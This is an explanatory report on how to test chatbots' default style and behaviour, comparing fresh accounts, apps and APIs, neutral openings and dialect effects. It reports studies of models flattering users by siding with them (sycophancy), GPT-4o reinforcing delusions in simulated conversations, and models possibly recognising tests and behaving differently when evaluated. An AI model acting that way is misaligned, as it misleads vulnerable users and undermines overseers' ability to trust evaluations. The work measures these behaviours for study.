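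Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect from profiles than Jain and colleagues did for Gemini or Claude. They used a different measure and averaged over 14 models, some of which almost never agreed inappropriately. They also used invented people and messages written to provoke agreement. Neither experiment shows how large the effect is in a real account, where memories may be sparse, out of date or irrelevant to the question.

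### What a fresh account leaves in place

A fresh account removes the stored profile, but the opening message can affect agreement more than the profile does. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent of those from users who seemed open to it. That gap of about 20 points is nearly three times the average effect of a matching profile. The two groups of messages also made different claims, so tone may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who habitually sounds certain could get a more agreeable chatbot even on a fresh account.

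The exclamation-mark model from earlier shows how stored information and a tester's habits can combine. The chatbot's default is 2 exclamation marks, the lively tester writes with 10, and the strength of mirroring is 0.4. Suppose the tester's old account contains a note that they enjoy enthusiastic replies, which raises the chatbot's starting level from 2 to 5. The first reply then contains 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 exclamation marks. On a fresh account, it contains 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2. The fresh account therefore removes 1.8 of the 5 exclamation marks above the default, and the other 3.2 come from mirroring the tester's style.

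A fresh account can move the result further from the default. If the note instead said that the tester wanted calm, professional replies, it might lower the starting level to 0. The first reply on the old account would then contain 4 exclamation marks, against 5.2 on the fresh one. The old account looks more accurate only because the note's effect partly cancels the effect of the opening. The fresh account is still more useful, because the tester can measure the remaining error by changing the opening, while it may be impossible to list everything an old account contains.

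Testers also bring expectations from earlier use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, the second received a description of the person based on a questionnaire, and the third received no personal information.

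Over the five days, people's views of how competent and useful the chatbot was changed, as did how close they felt to it. Repeated use explained more of these changes than personalisation did, though personalisation affected some other things, including how people shared information and sought advice. Some of the apparent effect of repeated use could have come from the study's routine, because the topic changed each day and participants kept answering similar questions. The experiment measured people's reactions, so it can't show whether the chatbot's style changed.

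Akbulut and colleagues found that people's impressions changed even when the chatbot had no memory of them. A tester who has used a chatbot every day for a year may judge the same reply differently from a newcomer, and opening a new account won't change that. The habits of phrasing that Zhu and colleagues found may persist too. A person's prose can also give a model clues about who is writing, even when the account has no history.

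## How is a clean session set up, and what does it fail to hold constant?

A clean session is a test chat in which the model receives no information about the user apart from the opening message. Even then, a tester using an app can't control the system prompt or check exactly which version of the model is replying.

Turning memory off is not enough. In a small example from an online forum, members tried a "seed prompt", text meant to bring out a particular persona in a chatbot. One pasted it into the ChatGPT app, using GPT-5 with memory and customisation off. The reply sounded much like the persona, though it was more carefully framed as a story. Another member used the API, where the prompt had little effect on GPT-4o. A related model, ChatGPT-4o-latest, sounded like a therapist on the first attempt and like a hypnotist on the second, after the tester raised the temperature.

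The testers also used different models and temperatures, and sometimes made only one attempt with a given setting, so these results don't show that the app brings out the persona and the API suppresses it. To find out what the app itself changes, a tester has to keep everything else the same.

### A protocol for clean sessions

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used only fresh accounts to send identical questions to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The earlier study by Wang and colleagues, led by a different Wang, studied 800 people's own accounts.

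| Step | Confound it addresses |
|---|---|
| New accounts, with the same plan and settings within each company | Old memories and chats, and differences between plans |
| Memory and chat history off | Information that the account gathers during the test |
| Tools off | Web searches and other tools that change the answer |
| New browser profile for each trial | Cookies and other data stored in the browser |
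| New chat for each question | Earlier questions and answers |
| One network for all requests | Different treatment of different networks or locations |
| App and API requests sent within seconds of each other | Updates between the two measurements |
| Five repeats, rotated among accounts | Random variation, and peculiarities of one account |

The researchers used five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, three Claude Pro accounts and three Google AI Pro accounts. Because the plans differed, they compared each company's app only with that company's API.

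Results are much harder to interpret without new accounts. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, asked 15 people to complete 11 psychological questionnaires and then put the same questionnaires to the chatbots they regularly used, which ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each questionnaire had a separate chat, but the chats ran on the participants' own accounts. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's scores and their chatbot's ranged from 0.44 to 0.88.

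If most people and most chatbots score high on some scales and low on others, a person's scores will correlate even with those of a stranger's chatbot. A correlation between people and their own chatbots is therefore not enough to show that the chatbots had taken on their users' personalities. To show that, the researchers would need to compare each person with other participants' chatbots, and each chatbot with the same model on a fresh account.

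Some steps in the table need more care than they seem to. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the app and the API, with a request not to use it. Their software typed the prompts because one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment, and it reselected the model before each question. It waited until every app and API session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them at the same time.

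The researchers also removed formatting from the replies before scoring them. This made the app and API answers comparable, but a tester interested in style should count emoji, headings and lists before removing them.

### How far the app and the API differed

The audit covered seven systems and nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six benchmarks measured general abilities such as science, arithmetic and common sense, and the researchers used a shortened set of 858 questions from these. The other three measured social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy. Benchmarks are a poor measure of tone, but their answers are easy to mark, which makes them a good way to check whether an app and an API behave alike.

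On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app in accuracy and 2.1 points higher in agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. For example, if a model gets a question right nine times out of ten, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent.

| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | API's lead in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
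| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The overall accuracy figure is slightly higher than the average of its column because the researchers used a different statistical model to estimate it.

The gap between the APIs and the apps was largest on the sycophancy test. The test used pairs of stories based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The writer was in the right in one story and in the wrong in the other, which reversed the perspective. A system counted as sycophantic if it sided with the writer both times. This happened in 21 per cent of pairs through the APIs and 33 per cent in the apps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 27 and 56 per cent.

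Sycophancy differed greatly between the app and the API, even on fresh accounts with memory off. Much of the overall accuracy gap also comes from the sycophancy test. On the other eight benchmarks, the API led by an average of about 2.4 points.

Models did not always score higher through the API. On social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9 per cent in the app and 91.5 per cent through the API, while GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 90.8 per cent in the app and 92.8 per cent through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking therefore ranked above GPT 5.3 Instant on this benchmark when tested through the API, but below it in the app.

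### Can API settings imitate the app?

If the app differed from the API only in its system prompt, a researcher could copy the prompt into the API and get the same behaviour. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using publicly circulated system prompts. Agreement between repeats in the API fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, close to the 94.8 per cent in the apps.

The researchers report that the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Their figures for the individual systems and benchmarks average about 3.8 points without the system prompts and 4.2 with them, so the reported averages may contain an error. The gap did not shrink meaningfully in either set of figures.

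The added prompts changed some results a great deal. The table shows how often three systems avoided siding with the writer in both stories.

| System | API | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

Adding a circulated system prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its app, made Gemini more sycophantic than its app and moved Claude Opus 4.6 further from its app. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real system prompts could still explain the gap. But the test shows that a researcher can't rely on a circulated prompt to recreate an app.

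When the researchers varied temperature and top-p for four models on two benchmarks, accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight combinations. Changing how much the models reasoned made a significant difference in only one of eight combinations, by 2.2 points. But the researchers did not try these settings on the sycophancy test, where the app and the API differed most.

### Differences between accounts and requests

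Companies can route different accounts to different versions of a model. To check for this, the researchers ran the social bias test three times on each of three accounts per provider. Scores on the Claude and Gemini accounts differed by at most 1.2 points. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 per cent. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as the gap between the ChatGPT app and API on the same test. The check is therefore good evidence against large differences between accounts, but not against small ones.

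In the account check, all three Claude Sonnet accounts scored about 84 per cent, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.1 per cent in the app during the main experiment. The difference is unexplained, but a change in the product or a labelling mistake could have caused it. This nine-point difference between two sets of app results is much larger than the 1.5-point gap between Sonnet's app and API on that benchmark.

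In their main description, the researchers say they used a new chat for each question, but in an appendix they say they ran the social bias questions one after another in a single session, with earlier questions still in the conversation. In a second check, they repeated the test with a new conversation for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1 per cent instead of 84.0, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7 instead of 93.9. Earlier questions therefore seem to have made little difference to these multiple-choice answers. They may affect tone more, because a model can pick up tone from its own previous replies.

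The hour and the day of the week also explained almost none of the variation in correct answers.

### Do the app and the API write in the same style?

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured style directly. In April 2026, they sent 50 health questions written by real patients to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. They asked each question three times in the app, using temporary chats without personalisation, and three times through the API with an empty system prompt.

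| Feature of the replies | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, app | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Headings per 100 words | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Replies with emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Replies asking for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |

A tester using the API would have concluded that GPT-5.3 almost never uses emoji when answering health questions, but more than a third of its app replies contained at least one. The patients' wording was identical in both, so mirroring alone can't explain the difference. The app's system prompt might, but Pu and colleagues did not test this.

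A tester can't make API results match the app by always adding headings or questions, because the direction of the difference changed between models. GPT-5.3 used more headings and asked for information more often in the app than through the API, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 more time to reason and access to web search, so the model version may not be the only cause of the reversal.

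Even the measured length of a reply depends on what the tester copies. In the app, GPT-5.4 displayed a short introduction about how it would approach the question. Its average app reply was longer than its average API reply when this introduction was counted, but shorter, at 380 words, when it was left out.

The medical content differed much less than the style. For GPT-5.3, the conditions, tests and treatments mentioned in app and API replies overlapped by 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for repeats within the app or within the API, so switching between them added little to the ordinary variation. An API test may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a chatbot recommends but a poor guide to how it writes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) likewise argues that safety evaluations should measure how systems phrase their answers, how consistent they are and which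 sources they use, as well as accuracy.

### Longer conversations about delusions and conspiracies

App and API can also differ over a whole conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used each of 14 openings once per model in the app and once per model through the API. Most of the openings were about conspiracy theories or experiences that suggested mania or psychosis. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. In the app, they used temporary chats on new accounts with the paid Plus plan.

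Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, and protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
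| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed slightly more in the app, but with only 14 conversations in each group, that difference of 0.31 could easily be chance. The larger GPT-4o difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap between GPT-4o in the app and through the API, both in reinforcing delusions and in raising the emotional stakes, was widest early in the conversation and disappeared after about turn 15. Testers who look only at the first few replies would therefore see the gap at its widest.

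The graders agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores across all behaviours (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.68 for suggestions of outside help, 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice. The finding about outside help is therefore more reliable than small differences in sycophancy or harmful advice. The main pattern still held for each grader separately and for GPT-5, which graded the same replies.

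Part of the gap may come from the researchers' use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In a different experiment, reported in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter because its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with an August run of the same openings, using GPT-5 as the grader both times. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API. By October, it showed far more protective than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a change in the grader or the simulated user is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's shift.

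The name of the GPT-5 endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) had not changed. It ended in "chat-latest" and, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. A tester who records only this name doesn't know which version they tested. Using a dated version, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, reduces this risk where a company offers one.

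### Finding the confounds that remain

A clean session can't control for hidden system prompts, routing, A/B tests, silent updates, location, browser signals or sampling noise. Testers can look for each of these, but a difference between two sets of replies usually has more than one possible cause.

**Hidden system prompts.** Where a company publishes its app's system prompt, a tester can save the current text with the results and check for changes during the test. The tester can also add the prompt to API requests to see how much it affects the replies. If the API then behaves like the app, the prompt plausibly caused the original difference between them. If it doesn't, the published text may be incomplete or something else may differ.

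The app may route a message to a different model from the one the user selected. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI had announced it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and that nothing indicated the API did this. If it happened during their tests, some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the app came from another model, which would help explain why the app's replies were less harmful than the API's. A tester can look for routing by sending matched sensitive and ordinary questions and checking whether the replies to the sensitive ones resemble another model's. The model name and response time may also give clues.

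In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users to compare them. To detect one, a tester can send the same opening message from many accounts at the same time and check whether replies vary more between accounts than across repeated attempts on one account. A tester with only a few accounts can easily miss the test. If a company gives an experimental version to 10 per cent of accounts, the chance that none of five accounts receives it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

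A tester can detect silent updates by repeating a fixed set of openings on a schedule. Scarso and colleagues repeatedly asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings in the app ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About a week later, they all fell between 70 and 75. The API average stayed at 24.8 throughout, so the change was probably in the app rather than the underlying model. xAI, the company behind Grok, published no explanation, although its owner, Elon Musk, had shared a post about an update to the system prompts.

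Automated methods can monitor APIs more cheaply. Some APIs return the probabilities of possible tokens as well as the chosen text, and a shift in these probabilities can reveal a change before the replies look different. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which suggested that undisclosed changes were common. Tracking probabilities cost an estimated 14 US cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions.

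*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability, because even a small change to the model can alter the output there. Neither method would have detected the Grok change, which appeared only in the app.

**Location and browser signals.** Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept all requests on one network, so their audit can't show whether location matters. A tester could check this by sending the same openings at the same time from two countries, using accounts with the same plan and language. Browser signals include cookies and the combination of settings that can identify a particular browser. To test whether these signals affect the replies, a tester could alternate between an everyday browser and a new profile on the same account.

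Repeated replies can differ even with the temperature set to 0. In 20 API runs at that setting, Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning gave ratings from 25 to 70, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 15 every time. A tester therefore needs to measure each model's sampling noise before looking for any other confound.

The number of repeats determines how small a difference the tester can detect. Suppose emoji appear in 30 per cent of replies from one account and 50 per cent from another. With ten replies from each account, the standard error of the difference is about 21 points, so the 20-point gap could easily be chance. With 100 replies from each, the standard error falls to about 7 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance.

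## Can an opening message be neutral?

No opening is completely neutral, because every message has a style. A tester can leave out slang, emotion and opinions, but a chatbot can also mirror plain, correct, unemotional prose. Plain openings are still useful, as long as testers treat the replies as responses to one particular style.

### What neutral wording achieves

A neutral opening removes cues that could push the reply in a particular direction. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 political and cultural topics. The five questions on each topic range from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative wording. The GPT-5 thinking model graded replies from GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5 for political bias. The models stayed close to objective after neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate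 bias after emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

Neutral questions therefore fairly represented how the models answer calm users but understated the bias in their answers to angry ones. However, the five questions on a topic can differ in more than tone. In one set, the neutral question asks whether young mothers are happy, while a charged one blames brainwashing for young women's reluctance to have children. Some of the measured bias may come from this difference in content.

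Testers also use neutral openings to make runs comparable, but any opening does this if it is reused word for word, even an excited one with three emoji.

### Why plain prose is still a style

An opening message with no exclamation marks can lead a chatbot to use fewer in its reply than it does by default, as in the exclamation-mark model. A complete, carefully punctuated sentence could likewise make a chatbot look more formal than it is with most of its users.

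Models may also favour standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, on tweets in African American English. The researchers split each tweet in two and compared how strongly each model preferred a continuation in the same dialect with how strongly it preferred one in standard English. All six leaned towards standard English even when the first half was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest bias.

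Continuing a tweet is different from replying to its author, so the result may not carry over fully to a chat. Still, it shows that mirroring has limits, which differ between styles. If a tester writes in standard English and gets standard English back, the reply may reflect mirroring, the model's own preference or both, and the tester can separate them only by opening in another style.

### What four kinds of opening leave in

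Testers have several ways to write a neutral opening. The examples in this table are invented.

| Opening | Example | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Bare greeting | "Hello." | Brevity, punctuation and the absence of a task |
| Plain factual question | "What causes tides?" | A topic, standard grammar and the expectation of an explanation |
| Questionnaire item | "I enjoy meeting new people. Agree or disagree?" | Fixed answers, the look of a test and possibly familiar wording from training |
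| Real message stripped of style | "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" | The user's situation, their choice of details and the editor's style |

A greeting gives the chatbot the fewest clues about style, but the reply shows little beyond how the chatbot greets people. It can't show whether the chatbot uses headings in a report or comforts someone who has lost a job. Even a greeting isn't fully neutral, because the tester must choose between "Hello." and "hey", which differ in formality.

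A factual question produces a more informative reply, but its wording can determine the format. One study that tried to keep its questions neutral included "What are 3 things we can do to improve America?" The wording calls for a list of three, and "we" suggests that the writer is American.

Questionnaire items let researchers compare their results with earlier work. But if the chatbot can answer only "agree" or "disagree", the reply has almost no tone to measure. Some standard items also appear widely online, so a model may have learned typical answers to them.

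Real messages have the most realistic content, but it is hard to remove their style without changing anything else. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. The workers were instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the tweets more formal as well as changing their dialect.

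The workers also removed swear words, although their instructions were to keep nearly all of them. In more than 10 per cent of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. One worker turned an abusive tweet into a polite question about men's tolerance for pain. If a chatbot answered those two versions differently, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of the insults for an effect of the dialect.

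### A neutral control that was not in the middle

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, compared two political personas with a neutral control that supplied no views. They used GPT-4o on three new ChatGPT accounts. One persona held views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and the other held views typical of Democratic voters. Neither persona named a party. They supplied the views through ChatGPT's memory in one version of the test and through custom instructions in another.

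They then asked eight questions in separate chats, including the one about improving America, and measured the overlap in the replies' wording with Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words that appear in both replies divided by the number that appear in either. If two replies each use 100 distinct words and share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

| Persona | Similarity to control, views in memory | Similarity to control, views in custom instructions |
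|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Republican | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The control's replies were closer to the Democratic persona's in both versions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu see this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. At the least, removing information about the user did not produce replies halfway between the two personas.

Shared words are a rough measure of shared opinions, though. The similarity between the Republican persona's two sets of replies was only 0.23, lower than either set's similarity to the control. The researchers asked most questions once per condition, so they could not show how similar two control replies to the same question would be. When they repeated the questions about recent events on another day, ChatGPT mostly chose different news stories for the same persona.

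### How much does wording alone change a reply?

A change in wording can affect a reply's style, accuracy and advice, and whether the chatbot answers at all. These effects need to be measured separately, because a chatbot could become chattier without becoming less accurate.

For style, the clearest evidence is still Doan and colleagues' test, in which the user's formality carried over into the reply while the request stayed the same. In Bardol's published table for GPT-4, 67 per cent of answers to negative wordings on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs were negative, compared with 8 per cent for neutral wordings and none for positive ones. This contradicts Bardol's claim that GPT-4's tone stopped following the user's on those topics, so the study can't support the idea that testers can avoid mirroring by choosing sensitive subjects.

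The language of the opening may also matter. Blevins's convergence scores for ChatGPT's 2023 models varied between languages, so a translated opening may not be as neutral as the original. OpenAI developed its political test in US English and says that bias can vary between languages, although early results showed the same main kinds of bias in other regions.

Tone can affect accuracy, but the direction depends on the model. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) asked four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, and ran each combination ten times. They set the tone by adding one or more sentences before the question, and added nothing for the neutral version.

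| Model | Neutral | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% (threatening) | 81.3% (neutral) |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% (threatening) | 82.4% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threatening) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 60.5% (sycophantic) | 73.0% (polite) |

Neutral wording produced the best score for two models and the worst for another, so it does not give a typical score across tones. The sycophantic and threatening additions were also much longer than the polite ones, so some of the effect may come from the extra text.

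Small tone effects do not always reappear in new runs. In an earlier study of 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent with very rude prompts and 80.8 per cent with very polite ones. In their new runs on 50 questions, the scores were 82.6 and 82.2 per cent. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) also found mostly small differences between tones in GPT, Gemini and Llama models, few of them statistically significant. Gemini's accuracy was especially stable.

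Praise may affect the quality of longer answers. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants asked ChatGPT to improve an answer. The average rating for improvement was 3.70 when they encouraged it to feel proud, 3.32 when they blamed it, and 2.84 when they kept a neutral tone. The ratings for blame and a neutral tone did not differ significantly.

Dialect appears to have a larger effect on accuracy than politeness, at least in small or older models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another. This comparison can show only losses, because it excludes questions that a model might get right only in dialect. Across all questions, average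 accuracy also fell, but by less.

Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave worse replies to prompts in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) tests whether even the positions of typing errors in a story influence a model's answers to unrelated questions.

The choice of comparison matters when measuring refusals. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B to complete about 2,200 short texts on sensitive subjects under each of six conditions, some with a stated user identity and others with the instruction in a dialect. The model gave 630 evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, when the user said they were a Black man, and 116 when the user wrote in African American English without stating an identity.

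Most of the drop from 630 evasive replies to 116 seems to come from leaving out the statement of identity, since standard English with no stated identity drew 95, slightly fewer than African American English did. A sentence of self-description may therefore matter more than dialect to a tester who wants to measure refusals. Haq and Saldías instead interpret the drop as dialect getting past the model's safety filters.

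Tone can also change medical advice. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used GPT-4o to rewrite some of the patients' descriptions in a more colourful, emotional tone and others in a more anxious, uncertain one. They asked five models whether patients should manage their symptoms at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Ten doctors judged a sample of the same cases.

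With the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority judgement 91.7 per cent of the time. The colourful tone lowered its score by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Rewriting could have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across changes in tone and gender, and Qwen lost 13.0. Those losses are harder to attribute to changed medical facts, although the facts can change without altering a yes-or-no recommendation.

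### What a tester's prose gives away

A model can pick up clues about a writer because those clues help it predict text. A person who writes "whilst" is more likely to write "colour" than "color", and a specialist is more likely to use technical terms. A model that learns such patterns can infer a writer's nationality or expertise from a message that mentions neither, and it may even recognise a particular person.

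In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous, never-published reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also identified the username behind 69 per cent of comments by people with more than 500 Reddit posts in the past year.

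Success depended on the model's familiarity with the writer's other work. Claude Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2 per cent of the authors it rated as completely unfamiliar. More reasoning helped with slightly familiar writers. For Reddit users it rated "a little familiar", Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 38 per cent at its highest.

A well-known blogger who opens a new account may therefore still be recognisable. Most testers have published too little for a model to name them, but their prose can still suggest their age, education or profession. A short opening message provides less evidence than a conference review, whose subject may also help identify its author. The models in the experiment were asked directly for a name, so the result doesn't show that chatbots in ordinary chats identify their users or change their replies to suit them.

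Asking an AI to rewrite the opening only partly solves the problem. Desai and colleagues found that this hides an author imperfectly, and it replaces the tester's style with an AI's. In their tests, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of texts written entirely by an AI. Those texts came from a collection that averaged about 750 words per text, so a one-line opening would be harder to recognise.

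### Changing one cue can change several

Testing one cue at a time is also hard, because the model can infer things about the writer from a single cue. Suppose a tester adds an emoji to an otherwise identical message and gets a simpler reply. The emoji might have affected the reply's style directly, or it might have led the model to treat the writer as younger and explain things more simply.

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in experiments where language models simulated human users. They gave each simulated user an age and sex, then had it discuss a book or film with an AI agent. The agent praised the work in one condition and criticised it in the other. The researchers then asked each simulated user about fixed traits such as race, citizenship and political party.

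A conversation about a film can't change a real person's race, so the answers should have had the same distribution in both conditions. The researchers measured the difference by adding up the gaps between the two sets of probabilities and halving the total. For example, if 60 per cent of users in one condition and 40 per cent in the other say they are Democrats, and the rest say they are Republicans, the difference is (0.2 + 0.2)/2, or 0.2. Most models showed substantial differences, which means that changing the agent's attitude had also changed who the model was pretending to be. Two smaller models showed very little difference in the film test.

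Gui and Toubia had already made the same argument about simulated experiments on demand for 40 products in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). In both studies, the models play a user. A chatbot reading a tester's message could make similar inferences, but neither study tested this.

Testers can adapt Lin and colleagues' check by sending both versions of an opening in separate sessions and asking the chatbot to guess the writer's age, country and expertise. If adding an emoji lowers the guessed age, the two openings also differ in the age they imply. They should collect the guesses in different sessions from the measured replies, so that the question about age can't influence those replies.

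*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that even a one-word edit changes several features of a text at once, including vocabulary and grammar. A single polite sentence therefore can't isolate the effect of politeness. Testers can write several polite versions of a message and compare them with rewordings that keep the level of politeness the same. If those rewordings change the reply just as much, the apparent effect may have little to do with politeness.

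### When a neutral question looks like a test

A question with perfect grammar and no stated reason for asking can resemble a benchmark item. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares maths questions from a benchmark with real messages from WildChat. It links larger models' recognition of tests more to context than to format. If that is right, rewriting a multiple-choice question as an ordinary sentence may not be enough to make it look like a real user's message to a large model.

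Benchmark questions and real chats differ in topic as well as style, so a model may seem to recognise a test when it has only distinguished maths from conversation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines whether apparent awareness is a response to surface features, including a "sterile prompt register". It also separates the question of whether models recognise tests from the question of whether they then behave differently, since evidence of recognition alone doesn't show that behaviour changes.

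A tester can make the same request as a bare question and in a believable message that gives a reason for asking, then compare the responses. A difference would show that results from bare questions may not apply to ordinary use. It would not prove that the model treated the bare question as a likely test, because the reason also adds information.

### Using many openings

Researchers can avoid relying on a single neutral opening by writing the opening in several styles and comparing the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that does this for political views, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposing sides, and a grader checks whether the replies are equally helpful and detailed, so neither prompt has to be neutral.

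Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. A high score does not rule out mirroring, because a chatbot that wrote an equally strong one-sided essay for each user would treat both sides alike while still mirroring each user. Anthropic therefore also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1's replies did so in 46 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5's in 35 per cent.

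To measure default behaviour in general, a tester can send every opening from every account and repeat each combination. This invented example shows the number of exclamation marks in replies to one request written in three styles, with two repeats in each cell.

| Opening | Account A | Account B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 1.5 |
| Plain | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 2.5 |
| Excited | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 6.5 |
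| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

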